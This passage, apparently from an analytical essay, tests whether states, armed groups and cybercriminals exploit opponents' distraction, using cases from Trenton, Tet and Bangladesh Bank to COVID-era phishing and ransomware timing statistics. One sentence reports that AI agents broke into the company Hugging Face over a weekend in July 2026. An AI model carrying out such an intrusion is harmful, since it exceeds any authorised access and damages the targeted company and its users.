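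The raw counts in the paper's appendix give that conclusion less support. States with scores of zero or below started at least one dispute in 16.3% of the years when the United States was at peace and in 17.2% of the years when it was at war, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among states with positive scores, the share fell from 17.0% in peacetime to 12.7% in wartime. The gap between the two groups therefore opened mainly because states friendly to the United States started fewer disputes, perhaps because some of them were helping to fight its wars. In the full model, the predicted increase is statistically clear only for scores below −0.3, and 87 of the observations are that low.

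A second measure of preoccupation also fails to support the idea. Kim and James took an index of American power and subtracted the power of any states the United States was fighting and that of the possible challenger. If dissatisfied states were waiting for American strength to drop, they should have started more disputes as this margin shrank, but the margin had no detectable effect on the disputes they started.

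States also did not challenge the United States itself more often when it was at war. Its war years made up about 27% of the observations and included 33 of the 139 such disputes, or 24%. Kim and James emphasise that four of the five disputes that became wars with the United States began while it was at war. But they seem to count a war against the United States as American involvement in a war, which would make this result nearly automatic.

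Their historical examples also have problems with dates. They suggest that Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 because the United States was in difficulty in Vietnam, but the last American combat troops had left Vietnam six months earlier. They also link the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil to the American role in Kosovo, but Pakistani troops had started to cross into the Kargil area before NATO began bombing in March. Errors like this don't show up in yearly data, where a dispute in January counts as a response to a war that began in June of the same year.

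### A rival's troubles at home

A government may also be busy with a recession, a revolt or a flood. Clark, Fordham and Nordstrom (2011), in *Preying on the Misfortune of Others*, asked when states exploit such troubles in an opponent. But a leader in trouble at home may be readier to fight, because a foreign enemy gives angry voters someone else to blame. A rival that expects this may keep quiet until the trouble has passed. In the data that Kim and James used, neither American unemployment nor a new president taking office had a clear effect on how many disputes other states started.

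Natural disasters raise the same problem. *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* predicts that long-standing rivals will clash again sooner after a sudden disaster, but it expects the stricken government to provoke the clash, because leaders who handled the disaster badly would want to distract the public. A border clash after an earthquake is therefore weak evidence that the neighbour took advantage of the disaster, unless other evidence shows that the neighbour started it.

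Rivals sometimes help each other after a disaster instead of attacking. After the earthquake in Turkey in August 1999, Greece sent rescue teams, and Turkey did the same when an earthquake hit Athens the following month. Relations improved markedly, although the two foreign ministers had begun talks before either disaster. Sawada writes in a draft paper on disasters and war that the evidence is mixed on whether disasters raise the risk of violent conflict. A disaster can give an attacker an opportunity, but it can also cause shortages that people fight over, or leave them with less to lose by fighting. A simple count of conflicts after disasters cannot separate these causes.

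### Israeli attacks and the American news

Durante and Zhuravskaya's study of Israeli operations is much stronger, because it uses daily instead of yearly data and makes it possible to tell what an attacker could have known in advance. Their records of deadly attacks run from September 2000 to November 2011. For each day, they measured how busy the American news was by adding up the time that the half-hour evening programmes of ABC, CBS and NBC gave to their top three stories unrelated to Israel or the Palestinians. When those stories are long, little time is left for other news.

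Busy news could coincide with Israeli attacks for other reasons. A turn in the Iraq war might fill American television and change Israeli plans at the same time. Durante and Zhuravskaya therefore listed events that were scheduled in advance and unrelated to the Middle East, such as American elections, presidential inaugurations and the football World Cup. Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, reports that Israel attacked on 53.2% of the days just before such events and on 38.7% of other days. After allowing for the season, the day of the week and recent Palestinian attacks, the difference was 11 percentage points, and the number of people killed was about one and a half times as high.

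The effect looks far smaller when predictable and unpredictable news are counted together. Four extra minutes of top stories on the next day's news, from any cause, were associated with a rise of only 3 percentage points in the chance of an attack, compared with 24.5 points when the extra minutes came from scheduled events. Military planners can't foresee most news, so including it dilutes the result. As a check, Durante and Zhuravskaya looked at 106 deadly disasters in the United States. These also filled the news, but Israeli attacks did not become more common before them.

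Attacks with missiles, shells and other heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, increased before busy news days, while attacks with light weapons did not. The timing of targeted killings of militants was also unrelated to the news. The army treats these killings as urgent because the target may be within reach only briefly. Attacks in crowded areas appeared to follow the news more closely than attacks elsewhere, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

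Planners apparently cared about the next day's news because its coverage was more personal. Durante and Zhuravskaya had analysts code hundreds of reports on NBC and CNN. American television was more likely to mention an attack on the day it happened, but by the following day reporters had reached the place, and their stories more often included funerals and interviews with relatives of the dead. In 2002 Moshe Ya'alon, who was soon to become head of the Israeli army, said publicly that the army flew helicopter operations after dark partly to make them harder to photograph. His remark confirms that publicity influenced when the army acted, though he was not talking about American elections.

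Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. Durante and Zhuravskaya had made no firm prediction about them, because publicity could turn Americans against the Palestinian cause but attract recruits and money elsewhere. Because several independent groups carried out the attacks, coordinating their dates would also have been difficult.

The aim was apparently cover rather than surprise. Targeted killings depend most on surprise, so they should have shown the clearest pattern if surprise had been the aim, but they showed none. The case meets the condition about motive better than almost any case of war between states. Durante and Zhuravskaya estimate that Israeli leaders would call off a marginal attack if they expected its news coverage to rank in the top fifth, but could not determine how many attacks Israel cancelled for this reason and how many it only postponed.

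Russia's invasion of Georgia on 8 August 2008, the opening day of the Beijing Olympics, is also cited as an example of suspicious timing, but it is a much weaker one. Georgia had begun shelling the breakaway town of Tskhinvali the night before, so Moscow did not choose the date alone.

### Distracted donors in Africa

Foreign governments that give aid can restrain a ruler who wants to crush protests, if they are paying attention. In *Hidden hostility*, Anderson, Francois and colleagues (2022) tested whether African governments became more repressive when their donors were busy with an election or a natural disaster at home. They gave more weight to donors whose aid was larger relative to the recipient country's income. If France supplied three-quarters of a country's aid, and aid equalled a tenth of the country's income, a French disaster counted as 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075.

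In nearly all versions of the test, repression did not change significantly. But demonstrations became less common after disasters in donor countries and on donors' election days. Anderson and colleagues explain this with a model in which the opposition also follows foreign news. Its leaders expect the government to be harsher while donors are distracted, so they call fewer people out to protest, which leaves the government fewer protests to repress. If this is right, a ruler can benefit from a window of reduced vigilance without cracking down during it, and a count of crackdowns would miss this effect.

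The measurements leave room for other explanations. One of the two sources on protests relies on the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse, and international agencies may report fewer African demonstrations when there is a disaster or an election in Paris or Washington. This is less of a problem for the other source, used for the main results, because it also draws on local reports. They did not measure television coverage in donor countries, and their only evidence that people there were distracted was a few graphs of Google searches.

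After a disaster in a donor country, violence against civilians rose in countries where there had been a riot in the previous week. Anderson and colleagues think that some government opponents switched from rioting to attacking government supporters in secret because rioting had become more dangerous. But their measure covers violence by any organised armed group, and state forces and rebel groups each attacked civilians on about 2% of the days in the data. Some of the increase could therefore be the hidden repression that the study set out to find. Elections in donor countries, which are known about in advance, produced no such increase.

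### Taiwan during the Iran war

When the United States went to war against Iran on 28 February 2026, it moved ships and missiles out of Asia, which gave China the kind of opening that planners fear. The transfers reduced America's ability to respond quickly to an attack but had much less effect on its ability to notice one. Satellites and Taiwan's radars still monitored the Taiwan Strait, and an invasion fleet would take weeks to assemble.

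China had neither invaded nor blockaded Taiwan by early December 2026. In the first two weeks of the war, Taiwan's defence ministry reportedly detected hardly any Chinese military aircraft near the island, where it normally counts several a day. Chinese ships stayed in the area, and larger groups of aircraft returned in mid-March. Possible reasons for the lull include the annual session of China's parliament and a visit to Beijing that President Trump was then planning. Commanders who wanted to test a distracted opponent would probably have sent more aircraft. A lull is also poor preparation for a surprise attack, since it makes the next large flight easier to notice. Before the 1973 war, by contrast, Egypt accustomed Israeli observers to its exercises.

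A large exercise around Taiwan during the war would also have been weak evidence of opportunism. China had held one on 29 and 30 December 2025, two months before the war and shortly after the United States announced a major arms sale to the island. Earlier exercises followed the August 2022 visit of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and the May 2024 inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. These dates fit a pattern of China responding to political events it dislikes, whether or not American forces are busy.

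One reading of China's restraint is that American distraction matters little to its decision, because a war in Iran does not remove the other obstacles to an invasion. Invading across more than a hundred kilometres of sea would be extremely difficult even without American intervention, and Taiwan had not sent its own forces to the Middle East. China's army also had problems. In January 2026 the government had placed its most senior general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation.

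China may have seen the opening but had no need to hurry, because American interceptor stocks may stay low for years. The war may also have deterred China by showing that Washington was willing to use force on a large scale. In that case, Chinese leaders could have concluded that the United States was short of missiles but more likely to fight.

The absence of an attack doesn't show which reading is right. Suppose the chance of a Chinese attack is 1% a year in normal times. Nine months without an attack would then have a probability of 99.3% if the war made no difference, and 97.8% if the diversion of American forces tripled the risk to 3% a year. These figures are so close that nine peaceful months are almost no evidence against the idea that distraction makes an attack more likely. Records of what Chinese leaders said to each other that spring would be far more informative, as Malin's notes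 are for Hungary in 1956.

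## Cyberattacks, repression and armed groups during the COVID-19 pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic occupied almost every government at once. Technology companies and police forces counted hostile acts online during the pandemic, and in spring 2020 many reported steep increases. But they counted very different things, and few of the figures could show whether attacks as a whole had become more common.

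### What the alarming figures counted

According to Google's *Protecting businesses against cyber threats during COVID-19 and beyond*, during one week in April the company's email service detected 18 million emails a day that used the pandemic to spread malicious software or for phishing, which is tricking people into giving up passwords and money. The service was also blocking more than 100 million phishing emails a day on all subjects. Google said that its filters stopped more than 99.9% of such messages, and that many of the pandemic emails came from old campaigns that criminals had updated.

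In August, INTERPOL (2020) reported an "alarming rate" of cyberattacks. One of its private partners had detected 907,000 spam messages, 737 malware incidents and 48,000 malicious web addresses between January and April, all related to the pandemic. These totals cannot show a rate of increase without a figure for an earlier period. The Next Web's *Google says it blocks 18M malicious coronavirus-related emails from your inboxes daily* (2020) reported that coronavirus-related phishing had risen by 667% since January. That percentage can also mislead, because hardly anyone outside China was worried about the virus in January, so almost any amount of such phishing in April would have been a huge increase.

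*Cyber Security in the Age of COVID-19* (Lallie, Shepherd and colleagues, 2020) describes how criminals registered large numbers of website names containing "covid" or "coronavirus". Registering a name is only preparation, and the owner may never use it. The paper also reports that people in Britain had lost £4.6 million to pandemic scams by the end of May 2020.

In April 2020 Tonya Ugoretz, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said that the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center was receiving 3,000 to 4,000 complaints a day from the public, up from about 1,000. Aspen Institute's *Going Viral* (2020) described this rise in complaints as a more than threefold rise in cybercrime. According to The Washington Times (2020), Ugoretz also said that not all of the extra complaints concerned the virus.

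The FBI received 791,790 internet crime complaints in all of 2020, according to its *2020 Internet Crime Report*. This was 69% more than in 2019, or about 2,160 a day compared with 1,280. Only about 28,500 complaints were related to COVID-19, under 4% of the total and about 9% of the increase. The Hill's *FBI sees major spike in coronavirus-related cyber threats* reports that at least 20,000 of these COVID-19 complaints had arrived by the middle of the year. Scams about the virus therefore seem to have become less common in the second half, while other complaints kept coming.

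### More attacks, or new bait?

In June 2020, Microsoft reported that attacks using the pandemic as bait had increased eleven-fold in the week after 11 February, when the World Health Organization named the disease. These attacks peaked in the first half of March but stayed below 2% of the attacks Microsoft detected each month, and worldwide malware detections hardly changed. Microsoft concluded that known attackers were using their existing malware and servers with new bait, at the expense of their other campaigns.

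The number of malicious emails that mention the pandemic can rise sharply while the total number of malicious emails stays the same. Suppose a company detects a million malicious emails a month, of which 1,000 mention the virus. Criminals then rewrite 10,000 of the others to mention it too. The number that mention the virus has risen by 1,000%, from 1,000 to 11,000, but the company still detects a million malicious emails. The share that mention the virus has risen from 0.1% to 1.1%.

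However, if all 10,000 emails had been additional, the total would have risen by only 1%, which normal monthly variation could easily hide. A flat total therefore rules out a large increase in attacks but doesn't prove that every pandemic email replaced another one. Microsoft's finding that the attackers and their tools were familiar is better evidence of replacement.

Google's figures imply that pandemic-themed messages made up a much larger share of malicious email than Microsoft's figures do, perhaps as much as 18%. Vumetric's *Google Sees Millions of COVID-19-Related Malicious Emails Daily* (2020) reports that Microsoft was seeing about 60,000 phishing emails a day that used the pandemic as bait. The two companies have different customers and may have defined pandemic-related email differently. Neither share shows whether the total amount of malicious email rose, and only Microsoft published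 a trend for that total.

Some security companies did report a rise in the total. VMware Carbon Black put it at 66%, according to Virtualization Review (2020). *The Evolving Cyber Threat Landscape during the Corona Crisis* (2020), a report from ETH Zurich, considers much of the media and company reporting from the first half of 2020 exaggerated, both in the number of attacks and in how new they were. Microsoft's flat total is more believable because the company also sells security software and so had little commercial reason to play down the threat.

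The new scams closely followed the news. Lallie and colleagues collected 43 reported attacks from around the world and found that 86% involved phishing by email or text message. On 17 April, the British government extended its scheme to pay the wages of idle workers, and two days later fraudsters were sending emails that offered the payments. Parents received false offers of help with school meals five days after ministers announced food vouchers. The matching subjects make coincidence unlikely, even though British ministers announced something almost every day that spring and any scam would have come soon after an announcement. Other scams matched no announcement, including one that promised a "goodwill" payment of £250.

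The fraudsters were clearly opportunistic, but they were responding to what their victims expected to receive. An email about wage support is more believable when the government has just promised it, even if banks and police are fully alert. The collection also relies on press reports and company blogs, which favour striking cases, so it can show how quickly some criminals reacted but not how many attacks there were.

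### Did more people become victims?

Police records suggest that the number of cybercrime victims did rise, at least for a time. In *Empty Streets, Busy Internet*, Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2021) used reports to Action Fraud, the British centre for reporting fraud and cybercrime. Because cybercrime had already been growing, they used earlier reports to forecast how many there would have been in each month of 2020 without the pandemic.

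N8 PRP's *Hands, face, cyber space* reports that hacking and other crimes that require a computer rose above the forecast first. Fraud followed in June and July and moved back towards the forecast in August, though shopping and dating fraud stayed high. Fraud may have lagged partly because some victims waited weeks for a parcel before realising that it would never come. Preliminary research on the first lockdown had found that the extra hacking reports came mainly from individuals, with much less change for organisations. If tired company security teams had been the main cause, one would expect most of the extra reports to come from organisations.

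People may also have become more willing to report crimes. Household surveys avoid this problem by asking a sample of people what has happened to them. According to *Making the most of cybercrime and fraud crime report data*, the survey for England and Wales found 24% more fraud in the year to March 2021 than before the pandemic, and 85% more computer misuse, such as hacking. Other crime fell by 19%. Reports to Action Fraud rose by 28% for fraud but only 16% for computer misuse, so most of the extra computer misuse went unreported. The surveyors had switched from home visits to telephone calls, which may have affected the answers. An American survey found no major change.

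The British increase in victims is consistent with Microsoft's flat total of attempts, because a larger share of attempts can succeed. If criminals make a million attempts and one in a thousand succeeds, there are 1,000 victims. If the success rate rises to 1.24 in a thousand, the same number of attempts produces 1,240 victims, an increase of 24%. Microsoft's detections would also miss the many frauds that involve no malware.

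Cybercrime may also have increased. Galaxkey's *Research team reports rise in cybercrime during COVID-19 crisis* describes work for Police Scotland by several Scottish universities and the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which collects data from criminals' forums and markets. The researchers concluded that the social changes of the pandemic were fuelling growth in the cybercrime economy. In *Turning Up the Dial* (2020), Anh Vu and colleagues from the Cambridge centre examined two years of deals on a large underground forum. Trading increased early in the pandemic, when lockdown gave many traders more time at their computers, but they bought and sold much the same things as before.

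### Why attacks succeeded

The most obvious reason for more victims is that people were doing more online. Complaints to the FBI about goods or payments that never arrived rose by 76% in 2020, to 108,869. If a household buys online twice as often, it has roughly twice as many chances to encounter a dishonest seller, even if it is just as careful each time.

Companies created weaknesses when they hurriedly opened their systems to staff working from home. Lallie and colleagues report more attempts to guess the passwords of remote-access systems. A poorly protected connection makes a company easier to break into even if its security team is alert.

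Fear probably made people easier to deceive. According to CDRinfo's *Microsoft Shares Threat Intelligence During Global Crisis*, Microsoft believed in April 2020 that phishing was succeeding more often because stressed people were clicking without looking. Microsoft also said that attackers had redirected their existing resources rather than gained new ones.

Here, reduced vigilance means that defenders were exhausted or distracted, and there is little evidence that they were. VMware Carbon Black warned that security teams were overloaded, which is plausible, since the same people often had to set up home working and watch for intruders. But Microsoft saw companies greatly increase anti-phishing training from April, and Mandiant found that the median time from intrusion to discovery fell from 56 days in 2019 to 24 in 2020. If defenders had generally stopped paying attention, that time should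 have risen.

Extortionists who lock a company's files announce themselves, so the fall does not prove that defenders had improved. In September 2020, Microsoft reported that such criminals had used the crisis to shorten the time they spent inside a network before demanding money, apparently because they thought victims would be more willing to pay during the pandemic. In the earlier arithmetic, greater willingness to pay raises V, the value of success, but may leave p, the chance that the defender stops the attack, unchanged.

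Some authorities deliberately checked less, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did with routine pollution reports. Relief payments are the clearest case involving online crime. Officials under pressure to pay quickly accepted weak proof of identity, as they had after Hurricane Katrina. In 2020, 406,375 people told the US Federal Trade Commission that someone had used their information to apply for a government document or benefit.

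Internet crime complaints did not fall when the pandemic ended, as they should have if it had opened only a temporary window. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, 27% more than in 2020. Reported losses grew from $4.2 billion to almost $21 billion over the same period, and more than a third of the 2025 total came from fraudulent cryptocurrency investments. These figures fit a lasting move of shopping, work and savings to the internet better than a few months of fatigue among defenders. There may still have been a short-lived surge in April 2020, when the FBI received 3,000 to 4,000 complaints a day. ASIS International's *FBI Logs 1 Million Internet Crime Complaints in 14 Months* implies a lower average of around 2,350 a day from mid-March 2020 to mid-May 2021.

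### Hospitals and vaccine research

Attacks on health services began early in the pandemic. Lallie and colleagues list an attempt to overwhelm the computers of Chinese epidemic prevention units on 2 February 2020 and phishing aimed at Chinese medical groups four days later. On 10 March, extortionists attacked a public health district in Illinois. Reports of an attack on a Czech hospital appeared on 14 March, two days after the government declared a state of emergency, and reports of one on an American health agency followed on 16 March.

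The suspicious timing of cyberattacks on hospitals during the pandemic is weak evidence of motive. Criminals had already been extorting money from hospitals for years. An intruder may also have entered a network weeks before the damage appeared, so an attack discovered during the emergency may have started before it. Journalists who would have ignored an attack on a small health district in 2019 had good reason to report it in March 2020. Showing that attackers chose the moment would require their messages or a count of attacks on hospitals that does not depend on news reports.

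Any attackers who deliberately timed their attacks to the pandemic may have been exploiting hospitals' desperation. A hospital full of patients can hardly manage for a week without its records, so it may pay a ransom sooner, even if its technicians notice the attack as quickly as before.

The timing of attacks on COVID-19 vaccine research is even easier to explain, because there was none to steal before 2020. Entrepreneur quotes Ugoretz on the "very high interest" that foreign countries had in information about the virus and vaccines. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused hackers working for Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research. Spies would have wanted this information however well the laboratories were guarded. The accusation shows that security services were watching for such attacks, although they may have missed others.

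### Lockdowns as cover for repression

Governments could exploit the pandemic too. *Opportunistic Repression* (Grasse, Pavlik and colleagues, International Security, 2021) tested whether African states became more violent towards their own citizens after imposing lockdowns, using monthly records from 49 countries between January 2017 and June 2020. It counted only state violence against unarmed people who were not protesting or rioting, so that police responses to demonstrations would not be mistaken for opportunistic attacks.

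The average country had 1.63 such incidents a month before March 2020. After the lockdowns began, the 49 countries together had about 79 more a month, which roughly doubled the average. Protests became less frequent and riots did not increase, so the states were not simply reacting to more unrest.

Nearly all the countries locked down in the same month, which left no good comparison group. Grasse and colleagues instead compared each country with its own past and allowed for earlier trends, the season and the spread of the disease. Their method cannot easily separate political repression from brutal enforcement of lockdown rules. Police who beat people for breaking rules will beat more people during a curfew, even if the government has no political aim.

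Uganda offers better evidence of intent. President Yoweri Museveni faced a difficult election in early 2021. Before the lockdown, state violence followed a similar course in districts that had supported him in 2016 and those that had not. Afterwards, it rose much more in opposition districts. For every additional 15 percentage points of opposition vote, the chance of state violence in a given month rose by about 5 percentage points more. Police may enforce a lockdown more heavily in towns, but a smaller difference remained after adjusting for population density.

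Enforcement was also selective. Museveni banned politicians from handing out food, and police arrested and tortured an independent member of parliament who did so, while ruling party members kept handing it out. This makes it hard to believe that public health was the only aim.

Grasse and colleagues argue that the pandemic helped such governments because foreign critics accepted restrictions they would normally have condemned. This cover did not depend on distraction, since foreign observers knew about Uganda's lockdown and many praised it. The earlier study of aid donors distracted by elections and disasters found no clear rise in repression, which suggests that a respectable excuse may help a government more than critics' inattention does. The effect in Uganda lasted only about two months, so any advantage was brief.

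### Armed groups under curfew

In March 2020, a year after losing its last territory in Syria, the jihadist group Islamic State used its newsletter to tell followers that Western governments and their security forces were overstretched and to urge them to attack. This is unusually direct evidence that the group wanted to exploit distraction. But a week earlier, it had advised followers in the same newsletter to stay away from places with COVID-19.

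In *Locking Down Violence* (2023), Dawn Brancati, Jóhanna Birnir and Qutaiba Idlbi found that curfews and travel bans significantly reduced Islamic State's attacks in Iraq, Syria and Egypt, especially in populated areas and outside its bases. Fighters had more trouble moving around, and crowded targets had emptied. A car is also easier to notice after curfew than in ordinary traffic, so soldiers at checkpoints may have become more vigilant even while their government was busy with the disease. The researchers thought the restrictions might have hurt other groups more, since Islamic State had large cash reserves and attacked mainly in rural areas.

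Michael Knights and Alex Almeida counted 566 Islamic State attacks in Iraq in the first quarter of 2020, compared with 292 a year earlier. The increase is weak evidence that the pandemic helped the group, because Iraq's curfews began in mid-March, when most of the quarter had passed, and the group had been recovering since 2019. By the end of 2021 its attacks in Iraq had fallen sharply. Curfews may have prevented some attacks even while the total was high.

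Lockdowns also hampered some criminals. The FBI reports a brief slowdown in frauds by people posing as technical support staff, who often work from crowded call centres. Some armed groups chose to hold back. Colombia's National Liberation Army declared a ceasefire for April 2020 after the UN called for a worldwide truce, then returned to fighting. Some groups had similarly paused after earthquakes and the 2004 tsunami.

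Worldwide deaths from organised violence rose from about 76,000 in 2019 to just over 80,000 in 2020 and about 119,000 in 2021, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. The 2020 increase, which ended a five-year decline, was due in large part to wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and the Ethiopian region of Tigray. Ethiopia's government had postponed a national election because of the pandemic, and Tigray's leaders held their own vote in defiance, which worsened the dispute that led to war in November 2020. The pandemic thus contributed to the war through the conflict over the election, whether or not it also distracted anyone who might have stopped the two sides from fighting.

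## Attacks on holidays and weekends, and what the figures show

Attackers can plan around a holiday well in advance, which they could not do with the pandemic before it began. Armies have long attacked on holidays, when fewer defenders are on duty, and security companies warn that cybercriminals now do the same. Many of these warnings leave out how much of the week falls outside working hours.

### Trenton and Tet

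On Christmas night 1776, George Washington led about 2,400 men across the icy Delaware River. The next morning they surprised some 1,500 German troops in British service at Trenton, New Jersey, and captured about 900. Washington had set the date and hour in a letter on 23 December, in which he called the attack necessary. Most of his soldiers were free to leave at the end of the month, so he could not have waited much longer. In a diary attributed to one of his officers, the writer predicts that the Germans will drink and dance at Christmas and be sleepy the next morning, but some historians doubt that the diary is genuine.

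The garrison was probably more tired than drunk, because raids by local militia had kept it on alert for days. Its commander, Johann Rall, had been warned of an attack. When a small American party fired on one of his outposts on Christmas evening, he seems to have thought this was the attack he was expecting. The weather was also so bad that an officer cancelled the usual dawn patrol.

The motive is clearer for the Tet offensive of 1968. According to Vietnamese histories written after the war, the communist planners chose Tet, the lunar new year, for surprise. Japan's planners had chosen a Sunday for the same reason, and Egypt's would choose Yom Kippur. Both sides had announced a holiday truce, and up to half of South Vietnam's soldiers had gone home. Some communist units attacked a day early, apparently because of confusion over the calendar. South Vietnam then cancelled the truce and recalled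 its troops, but many could not get back before the main attacks on 31 January.

The attackers entered more than a hundred towns and cities but lost most of them within days. They also lost tens of thousands of men, and the popular uprising they had hoped for never came. But the offensive turned many Americans against the war. The holiday helped the attackers in the first hours, but an offensive of that size would probably have shocked the American public on any date.

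### Four days at Bangladesh Bank

Intruders in a computer network can stay hidden for weeks and choose when to attack. An army's attack alerts the defenders, but intruders in a network can keep doing harm until somebody notices and finds a person with the authority to stop them.

On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, thieves who had been inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank for months began sending payment orders in its name. The orders, which totalled $951 million, went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept dollars. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, so nobody answered when the New York bank sent questions on Friday. Staff in Dhaka discovered the problem on Saturday, when the New York bank was closed. By then $81 million had reached a bank in Manila, where Monday was a holiday for Chinese New Year. Requests to stop the payments arrived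 that day, but the Manila branch paid out most of the money on Tuesday.

The dates are good evidence of deliberate timing. The thieves' accounts in Manila had been open since May 2015, and only a few Thursdays a year come just before a long weekend there. The delay clearly helped the thieves, but the timing does not explain why the branch paid on Tuesday, when the requests were already in its inbox. Luck limited the loss, since the New York bank stopped most of the orders partly because a word in an address matched a name on a sanctions list.

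### Three holiday weekends in 2021

Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to restore them. Between May and July 2021, it hit three large companies in the United States over the Mother's Day, Memorial Day and Independence Day weekends, according to Dark Reading's *CISA and FBI*. The first was Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. Vumetric's *FBI, CISA* (2021) reports that the second, the meat producer JBS, paid $11 million, and that the attack on the third, the software company Kaseya, spread to as many as 1,500 other businesses.

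On 31 August 2021, the FBI and CISA issued a warning, *Ransomware Awareness for Holidays and Weekends*. They reported an increase in "highly impactful" attacks at such times, but said they had no specific information about an attack on the coming Labor Day weekend.

Only the JBS attack, which came to light on a Sunday, fits the warning well. Colonial's control room found the ransom note at about five on a Friday morning and shut the pipeline down soon after. Mother's Day is always a Sunday, so it gives office staff no extra time off. The attack through Kaseya began around midday on a Friday, when most American offices were open. The criminals might also have lost their chance if they had waited, because Kaseya was preparing to fix the flaw they used.

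If Mother's Day counts as a special weekend, Father's Day should too, which makes four of the nine weekends from early May to early July that summer special. Three attacks spread at random over those weekends would all fall on special ones about 9% of the time. Coincidence is even more likely if the agencies picked these cases because of their dates.

According to BetaNews' *Ransomware attacks targeted at weekends and holidays*, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover began on a Sunday, and AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026. Such examples are easy to find, but there is a pattern only if attacks fall on weekends and holidays more often than expected by chance.

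### How much of the week is out of hours

If working hours run from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, they fill 50 of the week's 168 hours. The other 118 hours are 70% of the week: weekends make up 29% of the week and weekday nights 42%. Attacks timed at random would therefore fall outside working hours about 70% of the time.

The figure that security companies and journalists quote most often comes from FireEye, which found that criminals set off the ransomware outside working hours in 76% of the break-ins it investigated between 2017 and 2019. FireEye sold security services, as do nearly all the companies that publish such numbers. SecurityWeek reports that FireEye defined working hours in the same way as above, so the 76% is six percentage points higher than chance would produce. Paganini (2020), in *Most ransomware attacks take place outside the working hours*, divides it into 49% on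 weekday nights and 27% at weekends, which is slightly less than the weekend's share of the week.

FireEye had only "dozens" of cases, according to HSToday. With 60 cases, for example, an excess of six points could easily be chance. But Mandiant, which had been part of FireEye, found 76% again for 2023, mostly in the early morning, so there probably is a small excess.

The newest figures, from Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), show a larger excess. Criminals set off 88% of ransomware outside working hours, 18 percentage points more than expected by chance. Attacks were about three times as likely in an hour outside the working day as in an hour within it. But they were spread almost evenly over the days of the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays, so weekends again had no excess. The extra attacks came at night. Among 321 attacks of various kinds whose starting time Sophos could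 establish, 37% began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., a period that makes up 17% of the day.

Counts by day of the week show the same pattern, except for Fridays. The security ratings company RiskRecon found dates for 473 publicly reported attacks. Fridays had 19% and Sundays 15%, according to BetaNews' *Ransomware doesn't take weekends off* (2021), while an equal spread would give each day 14%. Security Boulevard's *Ransomware Actors Attack Most Often on Fridays* (2021) adds that Tuesdays and Thursdays had the fewest, which leaves Saturdays with 12 to 14% and the weekend with 27 to 29%. Fridays had about 22 more attacks than an equal spread would give, which is more than chance would usually produce. Criminals may have chosen Fridays to have the weekend ahead of them. In a later count of 1,454 attacks, Mastercard's *The 2024 State of Ransomware* (2024) put "nearly half" between Friday and Sunday,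 which make up 43% of the week.

Some alarming figures for nights and weekends are lower than an even spread across the week would produce. Arctic Wolf (2025) reported that 51% of its security alerts came outside business hours and 15% at weekends. ITPro's *Cyber professionals are losing sleep over late night attacks* presented this as a sign that hackers were timing their attacks. But there were more than twice as many alerts per hour during business hours as outside them, perhaps because employees set off many alerts themselves.

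### Why a survey found 52%

Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025) appears to offer the strongest evidence for a weekend effect. It reports that 52% of ransomware attacks came on a weekend or holiday. Weekends and about ten public holidays make up 31% of the year, so the excess would be 21 percentage points.

However, the 52% is a share of the companies that reported being targeted, and many companies are attacked more than once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, reports that 69% of the victims in the next Semperis survey had suffered several successful attacks within a year. A random day has a 0.69 chance of being neither a weekend nor a holiday, so if a company is attacked twice on random days, the chance that at least one attack falls on a weekend or holiday is 1 − 0.69² = 52%. If such companies answered yes when only one of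 their attacks fell on a weekend or holiday, the survey could have produced its result even if attackers chose their days at random.

The figure also differs between surveys, with an earlier Semperis survey putting it at 86%, according to BetaNews' *Attackers target holidays and weekends to catch enterprises off guard*. The later survey covered more countries, but that cannot explain the drop, because the result was 53% in North America and 50% in Britain. Criminals are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a year, so the surveys probably differed in whom they asked or how they asked.

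Semperis also found that 60% of attacks followed a merger, a stock market flotation or layoffs. These events could well distract staff, but large companies go through them often, so the figure means little without knowing what share of companies that weren't attacked had also been through one.

### Why the extra attacks come at night

Criminals may prefer to attack at night because fewer people will interrupt them. The victim's night may also be the attackers' working day. Many ransomware gangs are Russian-speaking, and 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. in New York is morning in Moscow. The time difference could not explain night attacks on companies in Europe, so separate figures for each continent would help show which explanation is right.

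The times when ransomware gangs name their victims online hint at the gangs' working week. Positive Technologies' *Ransomware operators' workday* describes a study of 16,699 victims named between May 2024 and May 2026. Only 16% of the postings came at weekends, and half came between six in the evening and one in the morning Moscow time, during the American working day. Whoever writes the postings seems to want an American audience. But a posting can appear weeks after the attack, so its timing is weak evidence of when the gangs attack. The same applies to the 25% fall in postings that Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026) reports for the week of Thanksgiving 2026.

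Successful attacks could be concentrated at night even if the attackers did not choose the hour. Suppose they try at random times, so that 30 of every 100 attempts come in working hours. If staff stop two-thirds of those and none of the other 70, then 10 attacks succeed in working hours and 70 outside them, which gives the 88% share outside working hours that Sophos found. In that case the figure would be good evidence that vigilance is lower at night but no evidence of opportunistic timing. Criminals probably choose the night to some extent, since they control when the software runs, but counts of successful attacks cannot show how much.

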